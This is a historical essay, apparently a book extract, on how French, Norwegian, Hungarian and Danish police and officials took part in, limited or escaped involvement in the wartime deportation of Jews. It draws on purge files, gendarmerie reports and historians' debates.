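Joly searched the files of the postwar purge for an explanation. He read through the roughly 4,000 files on Paris police officials accused of collaboration and found about 150 directly connected to the roundup and its aftermath. These contain arrest reports, the policemen's explanations, and statements by victims and concierges. Most of the prefecture's planning papers no longer exist, so these files are some of the best sources on what happened when police came to people's doors.

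These files need careful reading because a policeman under investigation had good reason to claim that he had let people escape, although the concierge's testimony often contradicted him. The files also cover only men whom someone had accused, so they probably overrepresent zealous officers relative to those who knocked once and left.

Still, the files show how much freedom the arresting officers had. Some searched thoroughly, while others let people slip away or said they would come back later, which gave families time to leave. These officers had not refused an order, and they could report that they had found nobody at home. Not every commissioner gave his men strict instructions. Joly thinks this local discretion explains part of the variation between districts. News of the roundup probably also travelled faster in crowded parts of Paris than in the suburbs.

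Concierges had nearly as much influence as the police. Parisian buildings did not display tenants' names, so an officer had to ask the concierge where a family lived. She delivered the post and collected the quarterly rent, which was due on the 15th, the day before the roundup, so she knew exactly who was in the building. Some concierges said a family had left when they knew it was at home, while others urged officers to search again.

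Many people had left home before the police arrived. Information leaked from the prefecture after the cards went out, and rumours spread through the eastern districts where many Jews lived. The Jewish resistance distributed a leaflet telling people not to wait at home. Théophile Larue, a Paris policeman, warned his Jewish neighbours, the Lictensztajns, and helped them get false papers and reach the south. Officials in Nancy also warned people before a roundup there. Yad Vashem France's *Désobéir pour sauver* (2020) credits policemen's warnings with saving thousands in Paris. Rayski gives most of the credit to the Jews who acted on the warnings and to the Parisians who took them in. The two explanations are compatible, because families who were warned still needed somewhere to go.

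The roundups of 1941 had taken only men, so many women probably thought that the warning did not concern them or their children and that they were safe at home. This would help explain why the police arrested almost twice as many women as men, though the 2,500 cards for men already in camps also contributed.

Police stations kept the cards of people who had escaped, and special teams visited their homes for several weeks, according to RAAR's *Rafle du Vel’ d’Hiv’*, a campaign group's account that cites Joly. The visits led to about 1,200 more arrests by the end of August. APHG's *Un symbole de la politique meurtrière de Vichy* gives a figure of about 4,000 for the same period, which presumably includes people caught elsewhere, such as on their way to the unoccupied zone. The Germans eventually killed nearly half the adults for whom the prefecture had drawn a card.

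Joly also rejects the story that fascist militants helped with the arrests in July. The code name "Vent printanier" ("Spring Wind") is another myth, though Rayski and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum repeat it. Some officers' reluctance reduced the number of arrests, but the ordinary Paris police still carried out the largest roundup in western Europe during the war. By comparison, roundups in Berlin, Amsterdam and the unoccupied zone each took 5,000 or 6,000 people.

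### The decision to deport the children

On 4 July, Laval offered the Germans the children from the unoccupied zone and added that the fate of those in the occupied zone did not interest him. On 10 July, he told his cabinet that he had acted out of humanity in persuading the Germans to take the children too, although Berlin had not yet agreed.

Most of these children were French citizens, because they had been born in France. APHG's *Une meurtrière mise en œuvre* estimates that the arrest cards listed about 10,000 children under 15, 8,000 of them French. The clerks could see each child's first name, date of birth and nationality. The agreement was supposed to spare French Jews, but neither the clerks nor their superiors seem to have treated this as a reason to stop.

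The police and the Germans had discussed handing the children to public welfare while the trains took their parents. On 17 July, with 4,000 children in custody, Bousquet's representative in Paris, Jean Leguay, and other French police officials urged the Germans to deport the children instead. According to Klarsfeld's text on PHDN, they reasoned that the children would help fill the three trains planned each week, that the police would not have to find other Jews, and that Vichy would not have to house and feed the children. Eichmann agreed on 20 July.

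The trains could not take the children at once, so French police separated them from their mothers in the Loiret camps, sometimes with clubs. The Germans deported the mothers early in August. On 15 August the French authorities moved the first of the children to Drancy in cattle wagons, some with only a misspelt name tag around their necks. Two days later a train left for Auschwitz with 583 of the children, 526 of them French. The police had put them among adults they did not know, to make it look as though families were travelling together.

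None of the children deported after the roundup survived. Joly, in an extract in APHG's *L'exceptionnalité criminelle de Vichy*, finds no comparable transports from Belgium, the Netherlands or even Germany. Leguay's arguments about train capacity, accommodation and police workload led French officials to deport thousands of French citizens whom the Germans had not originally demanded.

### The unoccupied zone and the halt of September

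No German troops occupied the south of France until November 1942, so the arrests there depended entirely on French officials. They first handed over people already in internment camps, 3,456 of them between 6 and 15 August, according to a French police summary in Jewish Virtual Library's *Vichy France*. On 26 August French police arrested about 6,600 more foreign and stateless Jews in a roundup across the unoccupied zone. Bousquet was not satisfied, and on 30 August he demanded harsher measures from the regional prefects.

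By then the arrests had become a public scandal. The Catholic cardinals and archbishops had written privately to Pétain in July. In August and September Archbishop Jules-Géraud Saliège of Toulouse and Cardinal Pierre-Marie Gerlier of Lyon joined Bishop Théas in protesting openly. The bishops mattered to Pétain and Laval because conservative Catholics were among their main supporters. The United States, which still had diplomats at Vichy, also pressed the government.

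On 2 September Laval asked Oberg to stop pressing for Jews from the unoccupied zone for the time being. He said he would do his best but could not deliver Jews "like goods in a Woolworth's". The two men also agreed to tell the public that the deportees were going to forced labour in Poland. Laval evidently wanted a pause and a better cover story, and had no moral objection to the deportations.

This refusal, though limited, left the Germans unable to use any of the thirty trains they had made available for October. Dannecker's successor wanted to proceed, but Oberg and Knochen were more concerned about public order, the fight against the resistance and French deliveries to the German war economy. Himmler supported them. Later that month Knochen warned Berlin about the consequences of arresting French Jews.

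Vichy suspended the mass roundups, but the Paris police continued with smaller operations. According to the police list in Jewish Virtual Library's *Arrest Operations in France*, they arrested Baltic, Bulgarian, Dutch and Yugoslav Jews on 14 September, Romanians on 23 September and Belgians on 28 September. They arrested Greek Jews in November and about 1,500 more people in February 1943, many of them elderly Poles. Each time, the Germans could add another nationality without breaking the rule that the French police would arrest only foreigners.

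### The refusal to strip naturalised Jews of citizenship

Because of this rule, the Germans wanted Vichy to cancel the naturalisation of Jews who had recently become French, so that the police could arrest them as foreigners under the existing agreement. Bousquet told the Germans on 1 August 1942 that Pétain and Laval would accept this for people naturalised after 1933, and Laval agreed in principle two days later. Negotiations over the law then dragged on for a year. The Germans had trains ready for large deportations between March and June 1943, but the expected arrests did not take place.

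Pétain finally refused in August 1943. The Germans did not punish Vichy for it, but they stopped relying on joint operations. Alois Brunner, an SS officer whom Eichmann had sent to France, hunted Jews of any nationality with his own men and squads that included French fascists.

Joly compares the numbers before and after Vichy's refusal. In two months in the summer of 1942, with the French police fully committed, Vichy handed over almost 26,000 Jews. In the year after the refusal, the Germans deported 23,300, although they now occupied the whole country and no longer spared French citizens. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the refusal. By late 1943 many Jews had false papers or hiding places, and resistance and Jewish aid networks had grown, so even a fully cooperative police force would have found fewer people. But these changes cannot explain the unused trains of October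 1942, because the halt came within weeks of the largest arrests.

Laval's government could therefore probably have refused in July 1942 as well. The Germans would have found it harder to do without the agreement then, because they had few police of their own and no troops in the south. Joly argues that Vichy's leaders did not refuse because they still expected Germany to win.

Despite the refusal, ordinary policemen still had to arrest foreigners. In January 1944 the Paris prefecture reported to Vichy's Interior Ministry that it had arrested another 643 foreign Jews, according to the *List of Documents* in a published edition of sources on the persecution.

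## Norway and Hungary: national police under governments that favoured deportation

Vidkun Quisling's government in Norway and the government that took office in Hungary under German occupation had their police arrest their own Jewish citizens from the start, whereas Vichy claimed to protect French citizens while its police arrested foreigners. Both governments put committed antisemites in charge of the police. Police in Oslo and gendarmes in Hungarian villages therefore took orders from national governments that wanted Jews deported, so it is as hard to separate conviction from obedience there as in France.

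### Norway: the stamp and the questionnaire

The Norwegian police began treating Jews as a separate group within weeks of the German invasion. In May 1940 they confiscated Jews' radios on German orders, according to Mendelsohn's *Actions Against the Jews in Norway During the War*, a 1975 lecture based on Norwegian State Police files and German records. The council of Norwegian officials then running the country learned of the confiscation only afterwards. The Germans also had local police list the members of the Jewish congregations in Oslo and Trondheim.

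Norway had only about 2,000 Jews. Reich Commissioner Terboven reported in November 1942 that the "Jewish question" had played no role there until then, and that Jews had been regarded as completely loyal citizens. His office preferred to leave anti-Jewish laws to Norwegians. In January 1942 it decided against sweeping official German measures, but it wanted Norway to restore the 1814 constitution's ban on Jews entering the country. Quisling's government did so in March, which kept the Germans from appearing to be the instigators.

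On 10 February 1942 Jonas Lie, the police minister, ordered Jews to have a "J" stamped on their identity cards. The German security police had approached his ministry about this the previous October, and the Norwegians had asked them who counted as a Jew. Quisling's party, Nasjonal Samling (NS), was meanwhile planning its own registration of Jews through its statistical office. Jews also had to fill in a questionnaire, and Lie added questions about "Jewish criminality" to the draft.

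Statistics Norway's *The persecution of Jews in Norway during World War 2* reports that the authorities found Jews mainly through names and addresses supplied by the police and the NS statistical office. Norway had so few Jews that the authorities did not need anything like the Dutch population register. The agency was responding to claims that its own records had led the police to Jewish homes.

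### The arrests of 26 October and 26 November 1942

On 22 October 1942, a guide taking ten Jews to Sweden shot a Nazi policeman on the train to Halden, near the border. Two days later the government passed a law that allowed the police to arrest Jewish men, although it did not contain the word "Jew". The law extended a 1941 decree on people suspected of breaking Terboven's ordinances to cover anyone suspected of intending to act against the state. The decree relied on a paragraph of the criminal code about measures against people such as alcoholics and the mentally ill. A policeman who looked up his authority for the arrests would have found ordinary references to Norwegian law. The Supreme Court judges who might have questioned this legal basis had resigned in 1940.

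The State Police, a political force that Lie had set up in 1941 under Karl Marthinsen, planned the arrests. Its officers filled out a separate form for each Jew and began arresting the men at 6 a.m. on 26 October. If someone was out, the police were to return at 8, at 10 and in the evening, and to repeat the procedure two days later. Police stations around the country also received arrest orders. Officers raided cinemas and asked at taxi stations about people who had fled a hospital.

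Each arrested man had to sign away everything he owned. Later that morning, the government passed the law confiscating Jewish property. Most of the men were sent to a camp at Berg, near Tønsberg, which was not ready for them. The leaders of the Norwegian Church protested on 10 November, without effect. A week later a new law required everyone with even one Jewish grandparent to register. Mendelsohn finds that this law went further than its German models. It also covered foreign citizens, which worried the German Foreign Ministry because the ministry had made promises to their governments.

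The women and children were then arrested at short notice, because the German navy had suddenly found a ship. The German police in Oslo informed Berlin of this on the night of 24 November. Berlin replied the next afternoon that the police should use all the space on board but leave out Jews with non-Jewish spouses. It also wanted the deportees to lose their Norwegian citizenship once they left the country, so that Norway could make no further inquiries about them.

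Knut Rød, a police inspector who ran the Oslo section of the State Police, organised the arrests in the capital. By the usual account, he assembled about 300 men, including ordinary policemen and NS members, and hired around 100 taxis. His force took the women and children from their homes to the pier, where they joined the men of their families, and handed everyone over to the SS. Most of the taxi drivers presumably treated it as a job. The police had more reason to see it as unusual because, according to *Jewish deportees from Norway during World War II*, this was the only time in Norwegian history that they had orders to arrest children.

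The ship, the *Donau*, left Oslo that day. The Germans counted 532 people on board, but their list has 531 entries. Mendelsohn found that two people appear on it twice and that at least one deportee is missing, so the number was probably about 530. Science Norway's *As Norwegian Jews were being deported, the Quisling government discussed working hours* gives 529, which matches the list with only the duplicates removed. It also reports that Quisling's ministers discussed Christmas working hours that day.

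The deportees reached Auschwitz on the evening of 1 December. According to the camp's chronology, the SS registered 186 men as prisoners and killed everyone else in the gas chambers. Survivors put the number of men admitted at 250. Norwegian historians usually say that only nine people from the *Donau* survived the war.

In February 1943 another ship, the *Gotenland*, took 158 more Jews, including many from Trondheim and northern Norway. Mendelsohn counts 25 survivors among the roughly 760 people deported from Norway during the war, while The Journal's *Norwegian police apologise for deportation of Jews during WWII* gives 34. The lower figure may include only those who returned to Norway.

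### Party members and ordinary policemen in Norway

By the common estimate, about 40% of Norwegian policemen joined NS during the occupation, so the Norwegian police are a much less clear case of routine compliance than the police of Paris or Antwerp. But membership is an uncertain measure of conviction, because Lie pressed his men to join, and a policeman could do so to keep his post or get a better one.

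Rød's career fits either explanation. He was a lawyer who joined the police in the 1920s and rose steadily before the war. He joined NS in January 1941, nine months after the invasion, and later moved to the new State Police. He left both in September 1943, for reasons that are still unclear. Norwegian courts acquitted him twice after the war. He could have been a believer who changed his mind, or an ambitious official who noticed that Germany was losing.

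The State Police could not have covered the whole country alone. The researcher Baard Herman Borge, cited in *Jewish deportees from Norway during World War II*, finds that Norwegian policemen and rural sheriffs, not Germans, made the arrests. The sheriffs had ordinary local duties, and many probably acted because they had orders from Oslo. There is less evidence of personal greed, since the confiscations benefited the state and Mendelsohn mentions no policeman who enriched himself.

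Fear of punishment explains some of the obedience, but the government did not execute a policeman for disobeying orders until August 1943, when it put Gunnar Eilifsen to death. Some policemen had taken risks before then. *Norske politiansattes deltakelse i arrestasjoner av jøder*, a study of police participation in the arrests of Jews, describes police employees as a diverse group and gives examples of officers who tried to prevent arrests. A German report of January 1943 named policemen among those smuggling Jews to Sweden.

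More than half of Norway's Jews escaped, most of them to Sweden. Police arrested the men a month before the women, which gave many families time to get away. The police also had that month to think about what they had taken part in, yet Rød still found enough men for the second operation.

German and Norwegian initiative are difficult to separate. Mendelsohn thinks the Germans were looking for an excuse to act and found one in the shooting on the train. In July, Terboven's office had already drafted an order to confiscate the property of German Jews in Norway. But the State Police planned the October arrests, and Norwegian ministers made several measures harsher than the German versions. The Germans seem to have decided that the Jews would leave Norway, while NS officials willingly organised the process and ordinary policemen supplied much of the manpower.

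In 2012, on the 70th anniversary of the *Donau*'s departure, Norway's police director, Odd Reidar Humlegård, apologised for the part Norwegian policemen had played in the deportations. He did so even though, according to the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's *We share a commitment to throw light on the still obscured shadows*, the occupation had placed the Norwegian police under SS control.

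### Hungary: Sztójay, Baky, Endre and Ferenczy

Hungary had persecuted its Jews for years before the Germans arrived. Its parliament passed three major anti-Jewish laws between 1938 and 1941, without German pressure. In 1941 the authorities expelled to Ukraine about 18,000 Jews whom they considered foreign, and the SS murdered most of them there. But the regent, Miklós Horthy, and his prime minister, Miklós Kállay, refused Hitler's repeated demands to deport the rest. About 760,000 Jews were still living in Hungary when German troops entered on 19 March 1944.

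Hitler had originally planned a full military takeover of Hungary. According to the introduction to *Gendarmes, Bureaucrats, and Jews* (Schulmann, Rich and Molnár, 2025), a collection of documents on the deportations, the SS intelligence officer Wilhelm Höttl argued that Germany would need fewer troops and could make better use of the country's food and industry if Horthy appointed a cooperative government. At a castle near Salzburg, Hitler confronted Horthy with the coming occupation. Horthy refused to give written consent, but promised not to resist and agreed to stay in office. On 22 March he appointed Döme Sztójay, his envoy in Berlin, as prime minister.

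The Germans favoured two prominent antisemites, László Baky and László Endre, but Horthy kept them out of the cabinet, so they became state secretaries in the Interior Ministry instead. Baky, a former gendarmerie officer who led the Hungarian National Socialist Party in parliament, took charge of the police and gendarmerie. Endre, who had already issued anti-Jewish decrees as deputy prefect of Pest County, controlled local administration and the "Jewish question". Together they could give orders to gendarmes, policemen, mayors and village clerks through the normal channels.

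Horthy told the new government that it could issue whatever anti-Jewish decrees it wanted without submitting them to him. This let him keep his distance from them. It also mattered to the gendarmes, because they had sworn personal allegiance to him and saw no sign that he objected.

Lieutenant Colonel László Ferenczy of the gendarmerie became the government's liaison with Adolf Eichmann, who had come to Budapest to direct the deportations. Ferenczy was not known as a pro-German officer and spoke German poorly. He took orders from Endre and advice from Eichmann's men, but in practice he ran the operation in the provinces. His reports to his superiors are the main source on how it worked.

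### Ghetto, search and train

On 4 April Baky told local authorities to have the Jewish communities draw up lists of their members within 48 hours. Three days later he signed a confidential decree announcing that the government would soon "cleanse the country of Jews". Gendarmes in the countryside and policemen in the cities were to remove Jews of every age from their homes and take them to ghettos or collection camps. Each person could bring 50 kilograms of luggage and food for fourteen days. Local officials were to seal the empty homes and list everything left inside.

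Ferenczy, Baky and Endre divided Hungary into six zones, most likely with Eichmann's help. Eichmann wanted to start in the north-east, where the approaching front gave them a pretext and he expected little political resistance. Endre had suggested beginning in Budapest, but Eichmann thought its Jews were too influential and left them until last. In each zone, Ferenczy and his superiors briefed the local officials. The gendarmes and police then collected the Jews, searched them for valuables and loaded them onto trains. Most trains went to Kassa, near the Slovak border, where the Germans took over.

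| Zone | Area | Dates of deportation, 1944 | People | Trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II | The north-east and northern Transylvania | 14 May–7 June | 275,415 | 92 |
| III | Northern Hungary | From 11 June | 51,829 | 21 |
| IV | South, east of the Danube | 25–28 June | 40,505 | 14 |
| V | South, west of the Danube | Early July | 29,556 | 10 |
| VI | Towns around Budapest | 6–8 July | 24,128 | 8 |

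The figures come from Ferenczy's reports. They add up to about 13,000 fewer than his final total of 434,351, partly because no final report survives for Zone III. The figure for that zone is the number of people in the camps just before the trains left.

Ferenczy and his colleagues shortened the process as they gained experience. In the first two zones, people spent weeks in makeshift camps and ghettos. From the third zone onward, on German advice, gendarmes took people straight to camps beside the railway and deported them within days. This also reduced the typhus outbreaks that had troubled the officials earlier.

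### Ungvár and the decision to deport

Nearly 9,600 Jews lived in Ungvár (now Uzhhorod in Ukraine), where they made up 27% of the population. The town's official papers for April 1944 are almost complete. On 2 April, five days before Baky's decree, the SS asked for the Jews of the surrounding region to be moved into Ungvár and other towns. An Interior Ministry official told the local administration to comply, although no law or confidential order yet provided for it. The Hungarian army stopped the move because it would have interfered with troop transport.

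The roundup began two weeks later. Gendarmes brought in the Jews of the surrounding county, and 21 committees, each with two policemen and two municipal employees, went through the city. They took the Jews to a former brickyard that the city had prepared for 20,000 people. The chief medical officer inspected it on 18 April and found one badly covered well and two latrines. He asked the mayor for clean water, more latrines and disinfectant. Within eight days the brickyard and a second camp in a lumber yard held almost 17,000 people.

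Mayor László Megay then wrote to the interior minister that the camp threatened the Christian population with disease, and asked him to remove the Jews urgently. The papers contain no sign that any official doubted or disapproved of the roundup. Megay presented his request as a public health measure, but he had helped create the conditions he was complaining about. Officials in Paris had used similar practical arguments for deporting children in 1942.

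Historians disagree about when the Hungarian and German authorities decided on deportation. Randolph Braham believed that Eichmann, Endre and Baky followed a master plan from the beginning of the occupation. Christian Gerlach and Götz Aly argued that the decision developed in stages, as Germany demanded labour and Hungarian officials pushed for more deportations. Krisztián Ungváry also sees a gradual process. László Karsai rejects the idea that there was a detailed plan, and also the idea that Endre pressured the Germans.

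The surviving records do not settle this dispute because neither side wrote down an agreement. On 13 April Sztójay promised the Germans 50,000 Jewish workers. Ten days later the German plenipotentiary, Edmund Veesenmayer, proposed deporting 3,000 Jews a day to Auschwitz, aiming eventually to remove all of them. In early May, after Endre and Eichmann had toured the overcrowded camps, railway officials raised this to four trains a day carrying 12,000 people.

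Schulmann and colleagues conclude that between 7 and 23 April German and Hungarian officials agreed on total deportation. They consider the earlier decree consistent with deportation but find no documentary proof of a finished German plan. The papers from Ungvár support their view. Local officials may not have known about Auschwitz, but they had put thousands of families into a brickyard where nobody could live for long, and they wanted the families taken away.

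### How many gendarmes and how many Germans

Accounts of the Hungarian deportations often mention about 437,000 deportees, 20,000 gendarmes and 200 Germans. The first figure is close to two wartime totals, Ferenczy's 434,351 and Veesenmayer's 437,402 (given in *The Holocaust in Hungary*). The deportations lasted eight weeks and averaged more than 7,500 people a day. The Germans sent about 15,000 of the deportees to Strasshof, near Vienna, to work, rather than to Auschwitz, and up to 80% of them may have survived.

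The gendarmerie's superintendent, Gábor Faragho, told the cabinet in June 1944 that the force had 20,000 men, and later research confirms this. Yad Vashem's *Gendarmerie, Hungarian* gives only 3,000 to 5,000. That seems too low, since the 1920 peace treaty had allowed a much smaller Hungary 12,000 gendarmes. Not all 20,000 took part in the deportations, and city policemen and civilian officials did a good deal of the work.

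The figure of 200 Germans is harder to defend. Eichmann's own unit had no more than 65 officers, other ranks and support staff, according to a telephone directory that Ungváry used. But seven other SS detachments had another 500 to 600 men, who could also take part in anti-Jewish operations. The Germans therefore had more than 200 security policemen, but still far too few to search the country's villages. They also had over 53,000 soldiers in eastern Hungary by May, but those troops were there for the front.

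### Conviction, plunder and routine in Hungary

Baky and Endre acted from conviction. Ferenczy's motives are less clear, but he did much more than obey orders. He investigated attempts to help Jews and overruled local exemptions. When he discovered that a gendarmerie captain, Endre Nagy, was hiding his Jewish wife, he had her arrested and started proceedings against Nagy. In Ungvár, a deputy clerk supported by police officials had let some prominent Jews walk out of the camp, and Ferenczy dismissed those responsible.

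Schulmann and colleagues consider the search for property possibly the main motive for the operation. Hungarian officials followed up every report of hidden valuables. Gendarmes beat and tortured people, sometimes with electric shocks, to find out where they had put their money. The rooms where they did this became known as "mints". Most of the proceeds were supposed to go to the state, and the editors find that local officials generally followed the rules of confiscation. But some enriched themselves, and the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum writes that individual gendarmes often extorted valuables.

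Gendarmes who tortured prisoners for their jewellery went beyond routine compliance. Their superiors encouraged the searches and punished almost nobody for the violence. Faragho told the cabinet that he had needed to discipline only three of his 20,000 men. The gendarmerie still kept up the procedures of a disciplined police force, and Ferenczy's patrols had to fill in a checklist that included bribery, irregularities and "excesses".

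Gendarmes also had ordinary career incentives. They were volunteers, mostly from villages, who served for at least six years and earned better pay and pensions than policemen. For a peasant's son, the job meant a considerable rise in status. Years of anti-Jewish laws had also accustomed officials to the idea that others could take Jewish property. Historians can rarely tell from the records which motive was strongest in a particular gendarme, and many probably had no reason to choose between them.

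The April decree required officials to deliver the inventories of Jewish property to branches of the Hungarian National Bank, but the bank refused to cooperate and forbade its branches to accept confiscated cash or valuables. The authorities used another banking organisation instead, and the plunder continued. Still, the bank's refusal makes it harder to claim that every Hungarian institution had to do as the government asked.

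### Horthy's halt of July 1944

By late June, the Allies had taken Rome and landed in Normandy, and the Soviet army was destroying the German front in Belarus. Foreign newspapers published accounts of the gas chambers at Auschwitz. The Pope, neutral governments and Hungarian church leaders appealed to Horthy, and President Roosevelt sent a warning. On 26 June Horthy told his Crown Council that he wanted the deportations to stop, but they continued.

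Baky and Endre were preparing to deport the roughly 200,000 Jews who remained in Budapest. They used a flag ceremony as a pretext to bring more than 3,000 gendarmes into the capital, where the force did not normally operate. Horthy heard rumours that Baky meant to use the gendarmes for a coup, and on 5 July he ordered an armoured regiment and an infantry regiment into the city. That night his palace commander summoned the leaders of the gendarmerie battalions and told them to withdraw, which they did.

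The same night, Horthy suspended the deportation of the Budapest Jews. Schulmann and colleagues see no causal connection between the two decisions. The foreign protests and Germany's defeats had been influencing him for weeks. The supposed coup may simply have made him willing to use force against officials he had allowed to act freely since March.

Horthy's order covered only Budapest. Men of the Galánta training battalion, one of the units that had just left the city, immediately helped to deport 24,128 Jews from the surrounding towns. They had obeyed Horthy's order to leave, and then obeyed the Interior Ministry's order to deport more Jews. This is some of the best evidence for role obedience in the Hungarian case, because the battalion's orders determined which Jews it deported, whatever the men thought of Jews.

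The Germans could not easily replace the gendarmes. Hungarian ministers had heard that about 1,000 SS men were waiting at the western border to carry out the Budapest deportations, but Veesenmayer denied it and said Germany wanted Hungarians to do the work. A Hungarian commander blocked Eichmann's first attempt to deport people from an internment camp at Kistarcsa, but a week later, on 19 July, Eichmann deported 1,220 of them. Five days after that, his unit took 1,500 people from another camp, at Sárvár. The prisoners at both camps were already in custody, and the two transports together carried fewer people than one typical train in May.

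Horthy could probably have stopped or greatly slowed the deportations earlier. In May, Hitler might have reacted to a refusal by removing him, and the German army was in a stronger position than it would be in July. But Eichmann had no more policemen in May than in July, and Höttl's occupation plan had depended on Hungarian cooperation. By the time Horthy acted, Ferenczy had deported the Jews from almost all the provinces.

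In July Horthy told Veesenmayer that he would allow the Budapest deportations once he had separated out the converted Jews, and in August his government agreed to a new starting date. After Romania changed sides on 23 August, Horthy refused to send any more Jews to Germany, and Eichmann prepared to ask permission to leave because he had nothing to do. Himmler suspended the deportations on 25 August to keep Hungary in the war.

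In October the Germans removed Horthy and installed the Arrow Cross, Hungary's fascist party. Its militia and the gendarmes then marched tens of thousands of Jews from Budapest towards the Austrian border.

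## Denmark: cooperation with Germany and the rescue of October 1943

Denmark's government passed no laws against Jews and never registered them, unlike the governments of France and Hungary. But Denmark cooperated with Germany more smoothly than most occupied countries did, and Danish police carried out some harsh measures against other groups.

### The bargain of April 1940

German troops invaded Denmark on the morning of 9 April 1940. The government surrendered after a few hours because it thought the German forces were too strong and feared the bombing of Danish towns, according to the National Museum of Denmark's *German occupation (1940-1945)*. Germany promised to respect Danish sovereignty, and Denmark accepted the presence of German troops. The king, parliament, courts, police and even the army carried on. The two governments dealt with each other through their foreign ministries,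 though both knew Germany could overrule the Danes on anything important.

According to Tamm's *Fem mørke år fyldt med moralske dilemmaer* (2023), most staff at the Ministry of Justice, which was responsible for the police, still dealt with family law, lotteries, traffic and names during the cooperation with Germany. In the summer of 1941 the ministry appointed a second permanent head, Eivind Larsen, for cases that involved the Germans. The existing head, Aage Svendsen, kept the other cases and so avoided morally compromising work.

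Larsen's officials wanted Danish courts, not German ones, to try Danes who acted against the occupier. In return, Denmark had to punish them severely. The reasoning was much the same as that behind the Belgian lesser-evil policy. In December 1940 the Germans arrested a Danish lieutenant colonel for agreeing to serve the British and wanted him executed if possible. Denmark quickly passed a law with sentences of up to life imprisonment for joining the Allied forces or sabotaging German war material, and a Danish court gave him a life sentence.

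### The limit on cooperation

The Danish government made it clear early on that it would not agree to anti-Jewish laws. According to the historian Michael Mogensen's chapter in Jensen and Jensen's *Denmark and the Holocaust* (2003), German diplomats in Copenhagen tried to avoid the subject with the Danes because raising it could lead the government to resign. Germany could then lose reliable food supplies and a useful piece of propaganda, and the diplomats could lose their positions to the army or a Reich commissioner.

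In January 1942 the Foreign Office in Berlin called for measures against Jews modelled on those in Germany, but none followed. Werner Best, the chief German representative, again advised against them in April 1943. In his *Report on the Situation of Danish Jewry and Public Opinion* (Jewish Virtual Library), he wrote that the Danes saw the matter mainly as a constitutional one and would regard special treatment of Jewish citizens as an attack on equality before the law.

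Dutch and Belgian officials had also cited their constitutions in 1940, but then carried out the measures. The Danish ministers were in a stronger position because the Germans wanted them to stay and believed they would resign. Germany also gave up little by waiting, because Denmark had few Jews. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, they made up 0.2% of the population in 1940, and about 6,000 were Danish citizens.

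### Communists and refugees

The government did not defend its communists in the same way. When Germany attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941, it demanded that Denmark intern leading Danish communists. The Danish police already had a list, compiled partly with help from an informer nicknamed "the Horse Thief". They added more names and arrested some 300 people, including a member of parliament.

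The president of the Supreme Court then persuaded the new justice minister, Eigil Thune Jacobsen, that the internments needed a legal basis. A law of 22 August 1941 banned communist organisations and activity, and let the minister detain anyone whose conduct gave particular reason to think they would take part in such activity. By then the police had held the prisoners for two months, and the law made their detention legal without freeing them. Thune Jacobsen, a former national police chief, later complained that the politicians had left him to take the blame.

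Denmark was also strict with refugees. Before the war it admitted fewer than a thousand Jewish refugees, apart from young people with temporary permits who were supposed to go on to Palestine. Jensen and Jensen describe how officials in the Foreign Ministry, the police department for foreigners and the border police followed the rules to the letter, even when an applicant was clearly in danger. They do not attribute this to ill will. Some officials argued that more refugees would encourage antisemitism.

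After the invasion, Denmark continued its prewar practice of expelling some refugees to Germany. Tamm puts the number of German emigrants expelled at between 100 and 200. Not all were Jews, but later Danish research traced about twenty stateless Jews whom the authorities had handed over. The Germans killed most of them. The government's principle of equality protected Danish citizens, but these refugees were stateless. Yet Svend Unmack Larsen, justice minister in 1940, is said to have cycled around Copenhagen to warn German Jewish refugees and help them get to Sweden.

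### The end of the government

In the summer of 1943 many Danes expected Germany to lose the war soon. Strikes and sabotage spread, and on 28 August the Germans demanded martial law and the death penalty for saboteurs. The government refused. The next morning General Hermann von Hanneken, the German commander, took over executive power and interned the Danish army and navy.

The permanent secretaries of the ministries now ran the country, as in the Netherlands and Belgium. They had agreed on the arrangement with a committee of nine members of parliament and representatives of the courts. The ministries could issue ordinances with the force of law, provided these did not violate the Danish sense of justice. Nils Svenningsen, the head of the Foreign Ministry, became their main negotiator with the Germans.

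On the same day, the Germans took over the Horserød camp, where the communists were held. Thune Jacobsen had raised the prisoners' fate at the last cabinet meeting, but his colleagues did not answer, and nobody released the prisoners in time. In October the Germans deported about 150 of them to the Stutthof concentration camp, near Danzig.

With the government gone, Best had little reason left to delay action against the Jews. On 8 September he asked Berlin to begin while martial law was still in force, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Best Proposes the Persecution and Deportation of Danish Jews*. Mogensen thinks Best considered the deportation inevitable by then. Best wanted the army to take the blame and hoped to get more German police into the country. A German military message of 20 September, published by Harvard Law School, reports that Hitler had agreed in principle. It also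 expresses doubt that there would be enough policemen to arrest some 6,000 people.

### The plan to intern the Jews in Denmark

As rumours spread, representatives of the Jewish community turned to Svenningsen. On 25 September he advised them that Jews should not leave in large numbers. He presumably feared that a mass flight would provoke the Germans.

By the usual account, the permanent secretaries discussed a few days later whether Danish authorities should offer to intern the Jews themselves, to keep the Germans from deporting them. The secretaries were divided but prepared to consider it as a last resort. The German raid began before they could carry out the idea.

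The permanent secretaries clearly meant to save lives, and a camp with Danish guards would have been far better than a German one. But under their plan, Danish officials would have had to draw up a list of Jews, and Danish policemen would have had to arrest them. The Germans could then have seized the camp at any time, as they had just done at Horserød and as Rauter had done with the Dutch labour camps a year earlier. The permanent secretaries may have had no better offer to make to the Germans, but leaving home was a better option for the Jews of Copenhagen.

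### The warning and the raid

Best told Georg Ferdinand Duckwitz, the shipping attaché at the German mission, about the coming raid. On 28 September Duckwitz warned Hans Hedtoft, a leading Social Democrat, and within a day or two the news had reached much of the Jewish community. USHMM's *Danes Help Jews Escape to Neutral Sweden* explains that Best had second thoughts about the political consequences. He needed the Danish administration to survive the deportation because his own position depended on it.

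The Germans brought in about 1,500 order police and 300 security police for the night of 1–2 October. They had to draw up their own list of Jewish homes, and Danish Nazis guided them to the addresses. The Danish police took no part. Best had forbidden the German police to break down doors, but some did. According to Humanity in Action's *Copenhagen* (2013), the operation was to last no more than three hours. The German police caught only 284 people because most Jews were no longer at home.

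Sweden announced on the radio on 2 October that it would accept all Jews from Denmark. More than 7,000 people crossed the Sound, the strait between the two countries, most of them within two weeks. They made about 600 to 700 crossings from more than fifty places, mainly in fishing boats.

The Germans caught another 190 Jews during October and November. They deported 474 people in all to Theresienstadt, where 53 died, most of them old or ill. More than 30 others died while trying to escape, some by drowning and some by suicide.

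Danish officials continued to press on behalf of the deportees, and Best and Eichmann agreed that the deportees would stay in Theresienstadt instead of going to an extermination camp. Two Danish ministry officials visited them there in June 1944. In Copenhagen, the Ministry of Social Affairs arranged for a welfare department to look after the property of those who had fled.

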